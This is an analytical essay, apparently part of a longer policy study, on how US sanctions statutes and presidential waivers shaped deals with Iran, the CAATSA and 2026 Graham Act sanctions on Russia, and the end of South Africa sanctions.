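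Harsher sanctions and the offer of limited enrichment were probably both necessary. Iran had refused to stop enriching under both milder and harsher sanctions, but the offer alone does not explain why it accepted the tight restrictions that came with it. Richard Nephew, who handled sanctions for the US negotiating team in 2013 and 2014, argues in *The Art of Sanctions* (2017) that pressure works when the pain outweighs the target's resolve, and that the sender must then recognise the moment and offer a way out. Congress helped greatly to inflict the pain. The executive branch offered the way out, which it could do only because the statutes contained waivers.

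The relief also came in small steps. Of the $7 billion, Iran received $4.2 billion in instalments of its own frozen oil money, about $700 million a month, while inspectors checked its compliance. Both sides kept to these terms long enough to extend the interim deal while they negotiated a final one. A president using waivers could run the kind of stepwise exchange that Schelling had recommended.

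### The bill that Obama promised to veto

Congress nearly added a further threat. In July 2013, days before Rouhani took office, the House voted to speed up the required cuts in oil purchases. In December, Menendez, Kirk and colleagues introduced a Senate bill with similar penalties that would take effect only if Iran broke the interim deal or the talks failed. By January it had 59 sponsors, one short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster and eight short of the 67 needed to override a veto.

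Supporters thought the bill would help Obama negotiate by showing Iran what Congress would do if it refused a deal. In his State of the Union address, Obama nevertheless threatened to veto it. The interim agreement committed his administration to refrain from new nuclear sanctions, and Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, had said that a new sanctions law would kill the deal even if the penalties were delayed. Members of Iran's parliament responded with a bill that would have required enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade, if the United States imposed new sanctions.

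The Senate bill also set terms for a final deal. To keep the new penalties suspended, the president would have had to certify that the agreement would dismantle Iran's "illicit nuclear infrastructure". Many of the bill's supporters took this to cover enrichment, which Iran had refused to give up. In two-level game terms, the sponsors were asking for something outside any plausible Iranian win-set.

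The bill never reached a vote, and the talks continued while it was pending. It may have helped a little, since Iran could see what would follow if the talks collapsed, but no public record shows Iran conceding anything because of it. Obama's public opposition to the bill may have mattered as much, because it gave Iranian negotiators some reason to think he could restrain Congress.

### Waivers instead of repeal

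The final agreement of July 2015, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), relied on the same waivers. Obama had to renew some every 120 days and others every 180. He could not expect Congress to repeal the statutes, and the exit clause in the 2010 act required far more than a nuclear deal.

In March 2015, in the last months of the talks, 47 Republican senators led by Tom Cotton published a letter telling Iran's leaders that a future president could revoke an agreement Congress had not approved "with the stroke of a pen". Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, dismissed the letter as propaganda and replied that revocation would violate international law. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018, as the senators had warned a future president could.

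Two months later Congress gave itself a formal role with the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act. The Senate passed it 98 to 1 and the House 400 to 25. Senator Bob Corker, one of its main authors, boasted that it took "power back from the president", according to Jonas and Davidson, two lawyers who studied the act. The act doubled its usual 30-day review period for agreements submitted during the summer, which gave the JCPOA's opponents 60 days to campaign against it.

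The extra time did not help the deal's opponents. To block the deal, Congress would have had to pass a resolution of disapproval over Obama's veto. On 10 September 2015, the Senate voted 58 to 42 to end debate on the resolution, two votes short of the 60 required, so it never reached Obama. The next day the House rejected a resolution approving the deal by 269 to 162.

Majorities in both chambers thus opposed an agreement that went into force anyway. Bargaining models predict this outcome when Congress votes on a disapproval that the president can veto, and that procedure allowed the deal to happen. But the Republicans who won the White House and kept both chambers in 2016 had no commitment to the agreement. Research on treaties suggests that a vote of approval might have made it last longer, though this Congress would not have approved it.

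### What the relief was worth

Iran carried out its side first, shipping out 98% of its enriched uranium and pouring concrete into the core of a reactor that could have made weapons-grade plutonium. The United States and the EU suspended their nuclear-related secondary sanctions only after the IAEA verified these steps in January 2016, as Just Security's *Time to Repeal INARA and Move Forward with the Iran MoU* (2026) recounts.

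The 47 senators had warned Iran in writing that sanctions relief could be revoked, and it still gave up the reactor core. This counts somewhat against the prediction that governments will hold back irreversible concessions when relief is easy to revoke. Iran was more careful on enrichment. It stored about 13,000 surplus centrifuges under IAEA seal instead of destroying them, so it could bring them back if the deal collapsed.

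Oil exports recovered to their old level within about a year, but banks were much slower to return. The US still barred American banks from dealing with Iran and still penalized dealings with the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces with large business interests. The French bank BNP Paribas had paid nearly $9 billion in 2014 for breaking US sanctions on Iran and other countries. In May 2016 Secretary of State John Kerry met European bankers in London to tell them they could now do legitimate business in Iran. Stuart Levey, HSBC's chief legal officer and a former head of sanctions policy at the Treasury, replied in a newspaper article that his bank had no intention of doing so.

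The difference between oil and banking probably comes from how long the relief must last for each deal. A refiner buying a cargo needs a few weeks of relief, while a bank financing a gas field needs a decade. Before the relief ended, Airbus had delivered only three of the roughly 100 aircraft that Iran had ordered. Chip sales are more like oil cargoes, since no later president can take back chips that China has already received, while cloud contracts and software support are more like bank loans.

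The Iran Sanctions Act of 1996 was due to expire at the end of 2016, and Congress renewed it for ten years, by 419 votes to 1 in the House and 99 to 0 in the Senate. Supporters argued that the United States needed the law in place so that it could restore sanctions if Iran cheated. Khamenei said that an extension would break the 2015 nuclear agreement. The White House thought the renewal unnecessary but consistent with the agreement, and Obama let it become law without signing it. The waivers stayed in place, so the sanctions relief did not change, but banks wary of dealing with Iran could see that almost every member of Congress wanted to keep the penalties available.

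### The US withdrawal

The Review Act also required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying and that continued sanctions relief was in the US national interest. Trump refused to certify in October 2017, which opened a 60-day window in which Congress could reimpose sanctions by a fast procedure. That month CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, proposed that Congress instead keep the waivers in place for as long as Iran complied with the deal. Congress let the window pass and did not adopt the proposal.

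On 8 May 2018 Trump announced that the United States would leave the JCPOA, although inspectors had repeatedly found Iran in compliance. He needed no new law or vote. He stopped renewing the waivers, and the statutory penalties returned after grace periods of 90 and 180 days. European governments urged their companies to stay in Iran and revived a regulation forbidding them to obey the US sanctions. Most large companies left anyway, including Total, which had signed a contract for another Iranian gas project the year before.

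Repealing the statutes in 2015 would not have stopped Trump from threatening foreign banks, since he could have done so under IEEPA instead. Repeal would have removed the penalties already written into law and perhaps made a withdrawal look more drastic. No significant group of members of Congress proposed also restricting the president's emergency powers over Iran.

Iran began to exceed the JCPOA's limits in 2019. In December 2020 its parliament passed a law ordering the government to enrich uranium to 20% and to restrict inspections unless it received sanctions relief. Rouhani opposed the law and later blamed it for preventing a return to the JCPOA in his last months in office. He may have been right, but Khamenei could have overruled parliament if he had wanted a deal, so Rouhani may just have wanted someone to blame.

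President Joe Biden's negotiators tried to restore the JCPOA in 2021 and 2022. Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave again, and the Americans said they could not legally give one. The Republican Study Committee (2022), the largest group of conservatives in the House, promised to reverse any relief that Biden granted. The demand for a guarantee was one of several issues over which the talks failed, and Iran had not pressed it in the same way in 2015.

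The law did not change, but its effect on Iran's income depended on enforcement, and the pressure meanwhile weakened. Iran's exports recovered to about 1.5 million barrels a day by 2024. Small Chinese refineries that had few dealings with American banks bought nearly all of this oil. Biden's officials penalised some of them but avoided a confrontation that might have raised oil prices.

### The return of UN sanctions

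The UN Security Council had lifted its own sanctions in 2016 on terms that made the relief easy to cancel. If a party to the JCPOA complained of serious violations, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, a kind of affirmative approval for relief. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not block the sanctions' return.

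Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on 28 August 2025, two months after Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites. A Security Council resolution to keep the sanctions relief got four of 15 votes, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. The EU then restored its own sanctions, including the oil embargo it had agreed in 2015 to end. Russia and China called the procedure invalid. The EU had kept its promise over seven years longer than the United States, and by then Iran had accumulated about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, so Europe's reversal was a response to Iranian conduct in a way that Trump's was not.

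### The 2026 memorandum and the Review Act

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The June memorandum that ended the war went much further than the JCPOA by promising an eventual end to all American sanctions and no new ones in the meantime.

Senators of both parties pointed out that the Review Act still applied. Roll Call's *Congress must review Iran agreement, senators say* (2026) reported that Lindsey Graham, a Republican, wanted the deal's architects to present it to Congress, and that Tim Kaine, a Democrat, reminded the administration of its legal duty. The White House sent the text to Congress on 18 June, which should have started a 30-day period with no relief from statutory sanctions, but the Treasury licensed Iranian oil sales four days later.

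The law professors Duncan Hollis and Orde Kittrie, who disagree about Iran policy, argue in Small Wars Journal's *Why Hasn’t the Trump Administration Complied with the Law* (2026) that the licence appears to have broken the act. They say Congress received neither the required assessment of how Washington would verify Iran's compliance nor the president's certification. The administration was apparently relying on an unpublished Justice Department opinion. It might argue that the Treasury used only its IEEPA powers and waived no statute, but that defence looks weak because the act also forbids a president to "refrain from applying" statutory sanctions under such an agreement. Jonas and Davidson (2022) had already listed the lack of recourse against a lawless executive among the act's failures.

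Just Security's article also concludes that the act applied, but it recommends that Congress repeal the act, or at least allow relief during the review, because a 35-day delay could wreck a ceasefire that depended on immediate relief. Congress designed the act for a slow nuclear negotiation, but by 2026 the agreement also had to stop a war.

The delay would have mattered less than the quality of the relief. The oil licence did not cover transactions with the IRGC, which plays a large part in the oil industry. Just Security's *Expert Q&A* (2026) explains that the State Department also gave no sign of waiving the statutory penalties on foreign buyers. A foreign company that relied on the licence therefore still risked punishment under the 2010 and 2013 acts. Companies were wary, and when the Treasury revoked the licence in July, they had ten days to wind up their contracts, although they had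 expected at least 60 days of trade.

An earlier licence that year, which had expired, let Iranian oil into the United States for the first time in decades, according to *OFAC Temporarily Authorizes Certain Iranian Oil Transactions* (2026), a client note from the law firm Paul, Weiss. Thirty years of statutes had not stopped a president from opening the American market to Iranian oil, but they did make foreign companies doubt that the opening was safe to use.

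### The extension to 2031 and the state of the talks

The 1996 act was due to expire again at the end of 2026. On 7 August the Senate voted 86 to 11 for a bill that extends it to 2031, as Roll Call's *Long-stalled Russia sanctions bill passed by Senate* (2026) reported, and Trump signed the bill on 18 September. Most of the bill concerns Russia, so the vote is weak evidence of how senators would have voted on Iran alone. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Advances Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act* (2026) presented the extension as a way to prevent a lapse in authority, much as supporters had in 2016. In June Washington had promised to impose no new sanctions and to end all its existing ones. The extension arguably did not break the first promise, because it only prolonged an old law, but it renewed one of the oldest sanctions that Washington had promised to end.

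The 60 days for negotiating a final deal had run out on 17 August without one. Indirect talks continued through the autumn. An official told The Jerusalem Post (*Donald Trump willing to bend on Iran sanctions*) that Trump would be flexible on sanctions if the nuclear talks progressed, and *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) still described quiet diplomacy on 9 November. Three days later Trump announced that he had told Vice President JD Vance, who had helped negotiate the memorandum, to concentrate on crime and corruption in American cities. He also said that the United States did not need a deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). Iran had already turned down Vance's proposal for direct talks for the time being, and the IAEA was asking for access to tunnels at Isfahan where it believes Iran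 keeps its enriched uranium.

Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said on 5 December that the June memorandum was still an "available basis" for negotiations (Xinhua, *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness*, 2026). In an interview published the next day, he said that Iran did not trust the United States but that Washington could earn its trust by meeting Iran's seven demands or by taking smaller confidence-building steps first (Xinhua, *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks*, 2026). Trump could take many of the smaller steps himself through licences and waivers, but he or a successor could cancel them just as easily. To meet the larger demands, he would need Congress to repeal laws that it has renewed or tightened under every president since Clinton.

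## Codified Russia sanctions, 2017 to 2026

Congress wrote its Iran laws mainly to make presidents impose sanctions, but with Russia it also wanted to stop a president from lifting them. The Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act (CAATSA) of 2017 wrote existing executive orders into law, required new penalties and gave Congress time to object to any easing. Supporters of a chip statute want roughly the same for the controls on China. In September 2026 Trump signed a second Russia law that codified many more orders but had a much looser waiver, which he used on nearly all of the law within a month.

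### Why Congress distrusted Trump

Trump campaigned in 2016 on better relations with Russia. In January 2017 US intelligence agencies reported that President Vladimir Putin had ordered an influence campaign to help Trump win. Michael Flynn, Trump's first national security adviser, resigned in February after misleading the vice president about his conversations with the Russian ambassador, which had touched on sanctions. Former officials later told reporters that the new administration had asked the State Department in its first weeks for ways to ease sanctions on Russia, and that some of these officials had warned Congress.

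The House passed CAATSA by 419 votes to 3 and the Senate by 98 to 2, margins large enough to override a veto. Trump signed it on 2 August 2017 but called it "significantly flawed". He argued that part of its review procedure broke the *Chadha* rule because it let Congress lengthen the waiting period without passing a law, though he said he expected to honour the waiting periods anyway. He also wrote, "I can make far better deals with foreign countries than Congress", whereas Schelling held that a negotiator can gain from having his options limited.

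The law did three main things:

- It kept six executive orders from 2014 to 2016 in force. They covered Russia's seizure of Crimea, its war in eastern Ukraine and its cyberattacks.
- It required penalties on several kinds of foreign company and bank. Under section 231, the president had to choose at least five from a list of 12 for anyone who made a "significant transaction" with Russia's arms industry or intelligence services.
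- Under section 216, the Russia Sanctions Review Act, the president had to report to Congress and wait 30 days, or 60 in summer, before ending a sanction on the law's list, waiving one he had imposed on a particular person, or issuing a licence that significantly altered Russia policy.

Section 216 even covered two Russian diplomatic compounds, in Maryland and New York, that President Obama had closed in December 2016 and Moscow wanted back. During the review period, Congress could pass a resolution of disapproval, which the president could veto.

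Before Trump had signed the 2017 law, Putin ordered the United States to cut the staff of its missions in Russia by 755. Dmitry Medvedev, then prime minister, wrote that the sanctions would last for decades and would be harsher than Jackson-Vanik, because a president could not suspend them without Congress. He made nearly the same comparison about the 2026 law.

### The arms buyers

Section 231 took effect at the end of January 2018. The State Department told Congress that it did not need to sanction anyone yet, because the threat of sanctions had already led foreign governments to drop Russian arms purchases worth several billion dollars. The same night, the Treasury published a list of Russian oligarchs to meet another of the law's deadlines. It later acknowledged that it had based the list on *Forbes* magazine's ranking of billionaires.

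The State Department had a reason to exaggerate, but the threat did have some effect. The governments that bought or planned to buy Russian weapons fared very differently:

| Buyer | Russian weapons | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| China | Su-35 fighters and S-400 air-defence missiles | The US sanctioned China's military procurement agency and its director in September 2018 |
| Turkey | S-400 missiles, delivered from July 2019 | The US sanctioned Turkey's arms procurement agency in December 2020 |
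| India | S-400 missiles, delivered from late 2021 | The US neither imposed sanctions nor issued a waiver |
| Indonesia | 11 Su-35 fighters | Its air force dropped the plan in 2021 |
| Philippines | 16 Mi-17 helicopters | The government cancelled the order in 2022, citing the risk of US sanctions |

Trump blamed Obama for the dispute with Turkey, a NATO ally, because Obama had not sold it American missiles. When the Russian missiles arrived, Trump expelled Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme but delayed sanctions for 17 months. In December 2020 Congress passed a defence bill that named Turkey's purchase and gave him 30 days to impose them. His administration did so three days after the Senate vote. He then vetoed the bill over other matters, and Congress overrode him. Congress had to pass a second, much more specific bill to make him carry out the original sanctions law. Turkey still had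 the missiles five years later.

India signed its contract, worth more than $5 billion, in October 2018. Congress had loosened the section 231 waiver that summer at the request of Defense Secretary Jim Mattis, who wanted flexibility for partners such as India that were moving away from Russian weapons. Neither Trump nor Biden made the finding that would have triggered sanctions, so neither used the looser waiver.

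Section 216 gives Congress a review only when a president eases a sanction already imposed, so a president who never imposes one has no report to send. A chip law that required Congress to review every relaxed rule would likewise give it nothing to review if officials stopped investigating smugglers or took a narrow view of which chips the law covered.

The US sanctions on China's procurement director, Li Shangfu, complicated diplomacy after he became defence minister in March 2023. That June, Beijing refused a meeting in Singapore between him and the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, and Chinese officials cited the sanctions. President Biden could have removed Li from the list, but he would first have had to report to Congress and defend making a concession to China to get a meeting. He left the sanctions in place, and the two men shook hands at a dinner. Beijing may have been using the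 sanctions as an excuse to avoid talks, since it had also frozen other military contacts.

### Rusal and the 57 senators

In April 2018 the Treasury sanctioned Oleg Deripaska, a Russian billionaire close to the Kremlin, and companies he controlled, including Rusal, which made about 6% of the world's aluminium. The metal's price rose by roughly a third within two weeks, and European governments worried about their factories. The Treasury kept extending the deadline for customers to stop dealing with Rusal.

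On 19 December the Treasury sent Congress the report that section 216 required. Deripaska would cut his stake in Rusal's parent company from about 70% to less than 45% and give up control of the board. In return the Treasury would take the companies off the sanctions list but keep Deripaska on it.

Democrats forced a vote on a resolution of disapproval. On 16 January 2019 the Senate voted 57 to 42 to end debate on it, three votes short of the 60 required, with 11 Republicans in favour. The House voted against the deal the next day by 362 to 53. The Treasury removed the companies from the list on 27 January.

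As with the Iran nuclear deal in 2015, majorities in both chambers opposed the president's action, but it went ahead. Even with 60 senators, the opponents would have needed seven more to override a veto. The review did force the Treasury to put its terms in writing and send its secretary to defend them in private briefings. Officials who knew that Congress would read the terms may have bargained harder with Deripaska, but nobody outside the Treasury can tell how much.

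The Rusal case is more encouraging about whether promises of sanctions relief can be kept. A target did what the Treasury asked and got relief less than ten months after the sanctions began, whereas Russia waited 18 years for release from Jackson-Vanik. CAATSA made this possible by allowing the president to lift sanctions on a person who had stopped the sanctioned conduct and promised not to resume it. But the concession came from a businessman, and nothing suggests it changed the Kremlin's conduct in Ukraine.

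No attempt to lift all six codified orders reached Congress in Trump's first term, so the votes on Rusal remain the main test of section 216. Trump may have held back from trying because of the law. But the officials who wanted to ease sanctions had lost influence before it passed, and his Treasury kept adding Russian names to its sanctions list.

Codified sanctions had a quicker effect on a private company. In December 2019 Trump signed a law to sanction ships laying Nord Stream 2, a gas pipeline from Russia to Germany, and the Swiss-based contractor Allseas stopped work almost at once. Russia finished the pipeline with its own ships in September 2021, so the threat of sanctions delayed it by more than a year. Biden had waived penalties on the pipeline's operating company that May to repair relations with Germany. In January 2022 a Senate bill to reimpose them won 55 votes to 44, again short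 of the 60 it needed. Biden imposed them himself in February, just before Russia invaded Ukraine.

### What CAATSA left out

CAATSA wrote into law the Russia sanctions orders that existed in August 2017. Most of the sanctions the United States has imposed since Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine rest on a national emergency that President Biden declared in April 2021, and a president could lift those without notifying Congress.

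In October 2025, Trump imposed sanctions on Russia's two largest oil companies, Rosneft and Lukoil. The law firm Steptoe (2026) reports that Indian refineries then cut their purchases of Russian crude from 1.5 million barrels a day to 0.94 million in one week. The administration later paused enforcement, first to support diplomacy with Moscow and then to ease oil supplies after the Iran war began. By July 2026, India was importing a record 2.47 million barrels a day. The sanctions cut a major buyer's purchases much faster than section 1245 had cut Iran's oil sales, but they lost their effect within nine months.

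Some of that increase came from the loss of Middle Eastern oil, which would have made Russian oil more attractive to Indian buyers even if Washington had kept enforcing the sanctions. Still, Moscow had seen an American president suspend the sanctions that hurt Russia most for reasons unrelated to Russian concessions.

### How the Graham Act got its waiver

Senators Lindsey Graham, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a new sanctions bill in April 2025. It had 79 co-sponsors within weeks, but the Senate did not vote on it for 16 months. According to The Jerusalem Post (2026), the Senate's Republican leaders held the bill back because Trump wanted to keep sanctions decisions in the White House. A president whose party controls the Senate can therefore block a popular bill without a veto if Senate leaders don't want to embarrass him.

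Trump signalled support for the bill in November 2025, on condition that he gained new tariff powers and kept his flexibility over sanctions, according to Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026). The tariff powers became more valuable to him in February 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA did not authorise tariffs. Graham died suddenly in July, soon after announcing a deal with the White House. His sister, Darline Graham, now a senator for South Carolina, offered the final version with Blumenthal, who told the Senate that it came from "painstaking—sometimes painful—negotiations" with the White House (*Congressional Record*, 7 August).

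The Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026) openly praised the provisions the White House had won in the bill, which gave the president "full Presidential discretion on waivers" and let him end sanctions after a peace agreement. It presented the bill as "strengthening the authorities he can use" rather than constraining him.

In August Gregory Meeks and Don Beyer, two senior House Democrats who opposed the Russia sanctions bill, warned that it gave Trump "the broadest possible waiver authority" over sanctions he could already impose but had declined to (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Beyer Reiterate Concerns on Senate Passage of Russia Sanctions Bill*, 2026). They also objected to the bill's tariff powers. In the Senate, Rand Paul, a Republican, tried to remove the tariffs on third countries but lost by 64 votes to 32. Blumenthal said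 the choice was "between this bill or no bill".

The Senate passed the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act by 86 votes to 11 on 7 August. The House followed on 16 September by 262 to 159, over the opposition of Democratic leaders (ABC News, *House passes Russia and Iran sanctions bill championed by Sen. Lindsey Graham*, 2026). Only three House members had voted against CAATSA, which also aimed to punish Russia. Many of the new opponents were Democrats who distrusted Trump at least as much as Congress had in 2017 and thought the bill would give him more power.

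### What the 2026 act requires

Trump signed the act on 18 September. It closed the gap that CAATSA had left by keeping in force every sanction under the 2021 emergency, "including with respect to all persons sanctioned" on the day before enactment (Senate-adopted amendment, as printed in the *Congressional Record*).

The act also set a deadline of 30 days for new measures. By 18 October the president had to:

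- review Russian officials, oligarchs, arms suppliers and oil tankers, and sanction those he found to meet the act's criteria
- impose sanctions on Russia's central bank, its largest state-owned banks and foreign banks that did significant business with those state-owned banks
- raise tariffs on all Russian goods to a rate of up to 500%
- raise tariffs to a rate of up to 100% on countries that were among the five largest buyers of Russian oil or gas and kept buying, and on the five countries that did most to help Russia evade oil sanctions.

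Bans on new American investment in Russia and on energy exports to it were to begin automatically on the same date.

Many of these duties were weaker than they looked. "Up to" 500% sets no minimum, so a tariff of 1% might have satisfied the law. The Congressional Research Service's *Tariff Authorities in the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act* (2026) also identified a problem with the dates. The president had to impose the tariffs on oil buyers within 30 days, but a country became liable only if it bought oil 30 or more days after enactment, so read literally the two periods overlapped by a single day. The Treasury secretary could exempt foreign banks by deciding that punishing them did not suit US economic or foreign policy interests. The Treasury also kept its power to issue general licences, which allow whole categories of transaction, and the act did not require it to report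 them to Congress.

Sanctions lawyer Jeremy Paner noted that the act's sanctions powers duplicated existing law (Hughes Hubbard, *Jeremy Paner Analyzes the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act*, 2026). Its tariffs were new, and they reach well beyond Russia because China is the largest buyer of Russian fuel. Steptoe expected the administration to avoid using them on Beijing while the October 2025 trade truce held, but thought they could be useful if relations soured. Although the law was about Ukraine, Congress had given Trump a new threat to use in talks with Xi.

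### Waivers and endings compared

The two acts differ most in how a president gets out of them:

| | CAATSA, 2017 | Graham Act, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive orders it keeps in force | Six, from 2014 to 2016 | All those under the 2021 emergency |
| Usual test for a waiver | National security interest | National interests |
| Wait before a waiver of an imposed sanction takes effect | 30 days, or 60 in summer | None |
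| Ending a sanction on a Russian person or company | The target has stopped the conduct and promised not to resume it | Russia has signed a peace agreement that Ukraine accepts and has stopped its attacks |
| Wait before an ending takes effect | 30 days, or 60 in summer | 30 days, or 60 in summer |
| Expiry | None | September 2031 |

Steptoe adds that the 2026 Graham Act, unlike CAATSA, does not require the president to renew a waiver every 180 days. The bigger change is that Congress no longer reviews waivers in advance. The president sends Congress a written certification and a report explaining it, and can issue the waiver the same day. One report can cover any number of waivers of the same section.

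By contrast, the act makes it very hard to end sanctions permanently. The president has to certify that Russia has signed a peace agreement "accepted by the free and independent Government of Ukraine". Congress used almost the same words in a 2024 law on frozen Russian state assets. Russia must also have stopped all military hostilities and any activities to "overthrow, dismantle, and subvert" the Ukrainian government. The 30-day review begins only after these conditions are met. To block the termination under the act, opponents need 60 senators to take up a resolution of disapproval and 60 again to pass it, the threshold they missed in the Rusal vote. The president could then veto the resolution.

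The peace condition applies to individual Russians and Russian companies as well as to the state. Even if the owner of a company in Rusal's position sold his shares, and the company replaced its board and broke with the Kremlin, the president could only waive its sanctions. He couldn't certify that it qualified for a permanent end to them until the war was over. CAATSA rewarded individual targets for changing their behaviour, but permanent relief under the Graham Act depends on what Putin does.

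Measures against non-Russian targets are easier to lift. The president can lift a tariff on India, for example, after certifying that India has stopped the conduct that caused it and has given reliable assurances about its future conduct.

### The October waiver

On 16 October, 28 days after signing the act and two days before its deadline, Trump issued an order titled *Implementing the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act of 2026* (White House, 2026). *Trump signs order waiving Graham Act sanctions on Russia* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the order "effectively neutralizes the law".

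EconoTimes' *Trump Waives New Russia Duties, Sanctions and Restrictions Under September Law* (2026) lists the provisions Trump waived, including both tariff sections, the new sanctions on officials and banks, and the bans on investment and energy exports. He also waived the subsection that froze the older executive orders and the whole section on termination, which contains the peace condition and the congressional review. The remaining provisions are mostly definitions, exceptions, penalties and the waiver power, plus the extension of the 1996 Iran sanctions act.

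The earlier sanctions stayed in place, but as executive orders that Trump can revoke. The waiver has no end date and lasts until Trump or the secretary of state decides that further action is warranted. The order only requires the US trade representative to keep monitoring Russian oil sales and report regularly. A week earlier, the Treasury had issued a licence, valid until April 2027, for certain transactions in Russian diesel.

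| Measure | Position after the October order |
|---|---|
| Sanctions under the 2021 emergency | In force, but no longer frozen by the act |
| New sanctions, tariffs, and bans on investment and energy exports | Waived indefinitely |
| Peace condition and congressional review for ending sanctions | Waived indefinitely |
| The six orders that CAATSA froze, and section 216 | Still in force |

Trump may not have had the power to waive all of this. The act allows him to waive a sanction on a foreign person, a restriction on a person, or a tariff. The termination section is none of these in any ordinary sense, because it sets out what the president must do before he can end a sanction for good. If he could waive that section, he could always avoid the peace condition, and Congress would have had little reason to write it. It would be difficult to get a court to rule that he lacked this power, because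 a Russian company that benefited from an unlawful delisting would have no reason to sue, and courts rarely allow members of Congress to bring such cases.

The episode is about as clear a test of an easily used waiver as the historical record offers. Congress passed a detailed law by a large margin, and the president signed it, then set it aside before its main provisions took effect, less than three weeks before the midterm elections. Doing so required only a certification and a report. The result is what the bargaining models predict for an unlimited waiver. It also counts against Tama's more hopeful finding that presidents with a waiver mostly impose the sanctions anyway. That pattern probably depends on presidents who broadly agree with Congress or find using a waiver embarrassing, whereas Trump had advertised his discretion before the vote.

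### Ukraine's consent and Russia's incentives

Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky thanked the Senate in August, and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen welcomed the vote as a complement to Europe's latest sanctions, according to Cyprus Mail's *Sweeping Russia energy sanctions head toward US Senate passage* (2026). Their support makes sense because, before the act, Trump could have offered Putin an end to most of the sanctions without asking Ukraine. The act made Ukraine's acceptance of a peace agreement a condition for ending them permanently, which in Putnam's terms gave Kyiv a vote on ratifying part of any American deal with Moscow.

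That condition might have improved the terms of a settlement. To get sanctions relief, Putin would have had to offer Ukraine something it could accept, instead of bargaining with Trump alone. If Trump wanted a settlement that Ukraine could accept, the condition would also have strengthened his position, because he could have truthfully told Putin that he couldn't end the sanctions any other way. But if Putin was unwilling to accept any terms that Ukraine could, the condition would have prevented a deal, as a very hawkish Congress does in the models.

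On the second reading, the act offers Russia little for signing. The ban on "any activities" to subvert Ukraine's government is open-ended, and a future president who wanted to keep the sanctions could always find some. Even a president willing to lift sanctions could end only those in this act. Russia would still face CAATSA, the 2012 Magnitsky Act, and the 2022 laws that suspended its normal trade status and banned imports of its oil. The Congressional Research Service noted that the new law did not appear to repeal the oil ban, so part of the 500% tariff would have fallen on goods that nobody could import anyway. After Jackson-Vanik, Russian officials can hardly expect Congress to repeal these laws quickly in return for peace.

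The five-year sunset limits this problem a little. Jackson-Vanik and CAATSA have no expiry date, whereas the Graham Act's freeze on sanctions will lapse in September 2031 unless Congress renews it. A lapse would end the peace condition, but the sanctions would continue under the executive orders for as long as presidents renewed the emergency. Moscow could wait for the sunset, but that would be a poor bet given how easily Congress renewed the Iran act in 2016 and again this year.

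Both readings depend on the act binding the president, but most of it has not bound him since 16 October. Trump can now ease the sanctions under the 2021 emergency without Kyiv's consent, so the act doesn't protect Ukraine from a deal made without it. The remaining protection comes from CAATSA, which still requires a report and a wait before he ends the older sanctions over Crimea and eastern Ukraine. The promise to Moscow is also no more reliable than before, because Trump or his successor could end the waiver in a day, and the new sanctions and tariffs would become mandatory again.

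The act has probably had little effect on peace talks. Russia faced the threat of the new measures for four weeks, after the White House had publicly stressed that waivers were up to Trump. Trump gave up that threat without announcing a Russian concession in return. When he was asked on the day of the order whether Putin had started the war, he did not answer directly and said he wanted it to end. If he meant the waiver as a gesture to bring Putin closer to a settlement, the act had given him something to waive, a use for codified sanctions that its sponsors did not mention.

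## Laws that ended on time, stayed frozen or went unenforced: South Africa, Cuba, Syria and TikTok

Trump used a waiver that Congress had written into the Graham Act, but in 2025 he had suspended a law on the video app TikTok for a year without one, and nobody stopped him. Restrictions on South Africa ended roughly as Congress planned, while those on Cuba have stayed in place for decades. Congress renewed its sanctions on Syria after their target had fled the country, then repealed them a year later. Four cases are too few to show how common each outcome is, but their differences help explain the results.

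### South Africa: a list the government could complete

In October 1986 Congress passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act over President Reagan's veto, by 313 votes to 83 in the House and 78 to 21 in the Senate. The act banned new American investment in South Africa and imports of its coal, uranium, steel and farm products. It also barred exports of computers to the police, the army and the agencies that enforced apartheid, an early case of Congress restricting computing power by law.

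Under section 311 of U.S. Congress' *Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act of 1986* (1986), the main sanctions "shall terminate" if the South African government did five things:

- released Nelson Mandela and everyone persecuted for their political beliefs or unduly detained without trial
- ended the state of emergency and released those held under it
- legalised democratic political parties and let people of all races take part in politics
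- repealed the Group Areas Act and the Population Registration Act, which segregated housing and classified people by race
- agreed to negotiate in good faith with representatives of the black majority, without preconditions.

Congress had no vote if the government met all five conditions. If it released the prisoners, met three of the other four and made substantial progress against apartheid, the president could ease the sanctions after 30 days unless Congress passed a resolution to stop him.

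President F. W. de Klerk could do everything on the list without giving up office. He legalised the African National Congress (ANC) and freed Mandela in February 1990, and parliament repealed the last of the listed race laws in June 1991. On 10 July President George H. W. Bush issued an order concluding that South Africa had taken all the steps and that the sanctions had therefore ended (Bush 1991).

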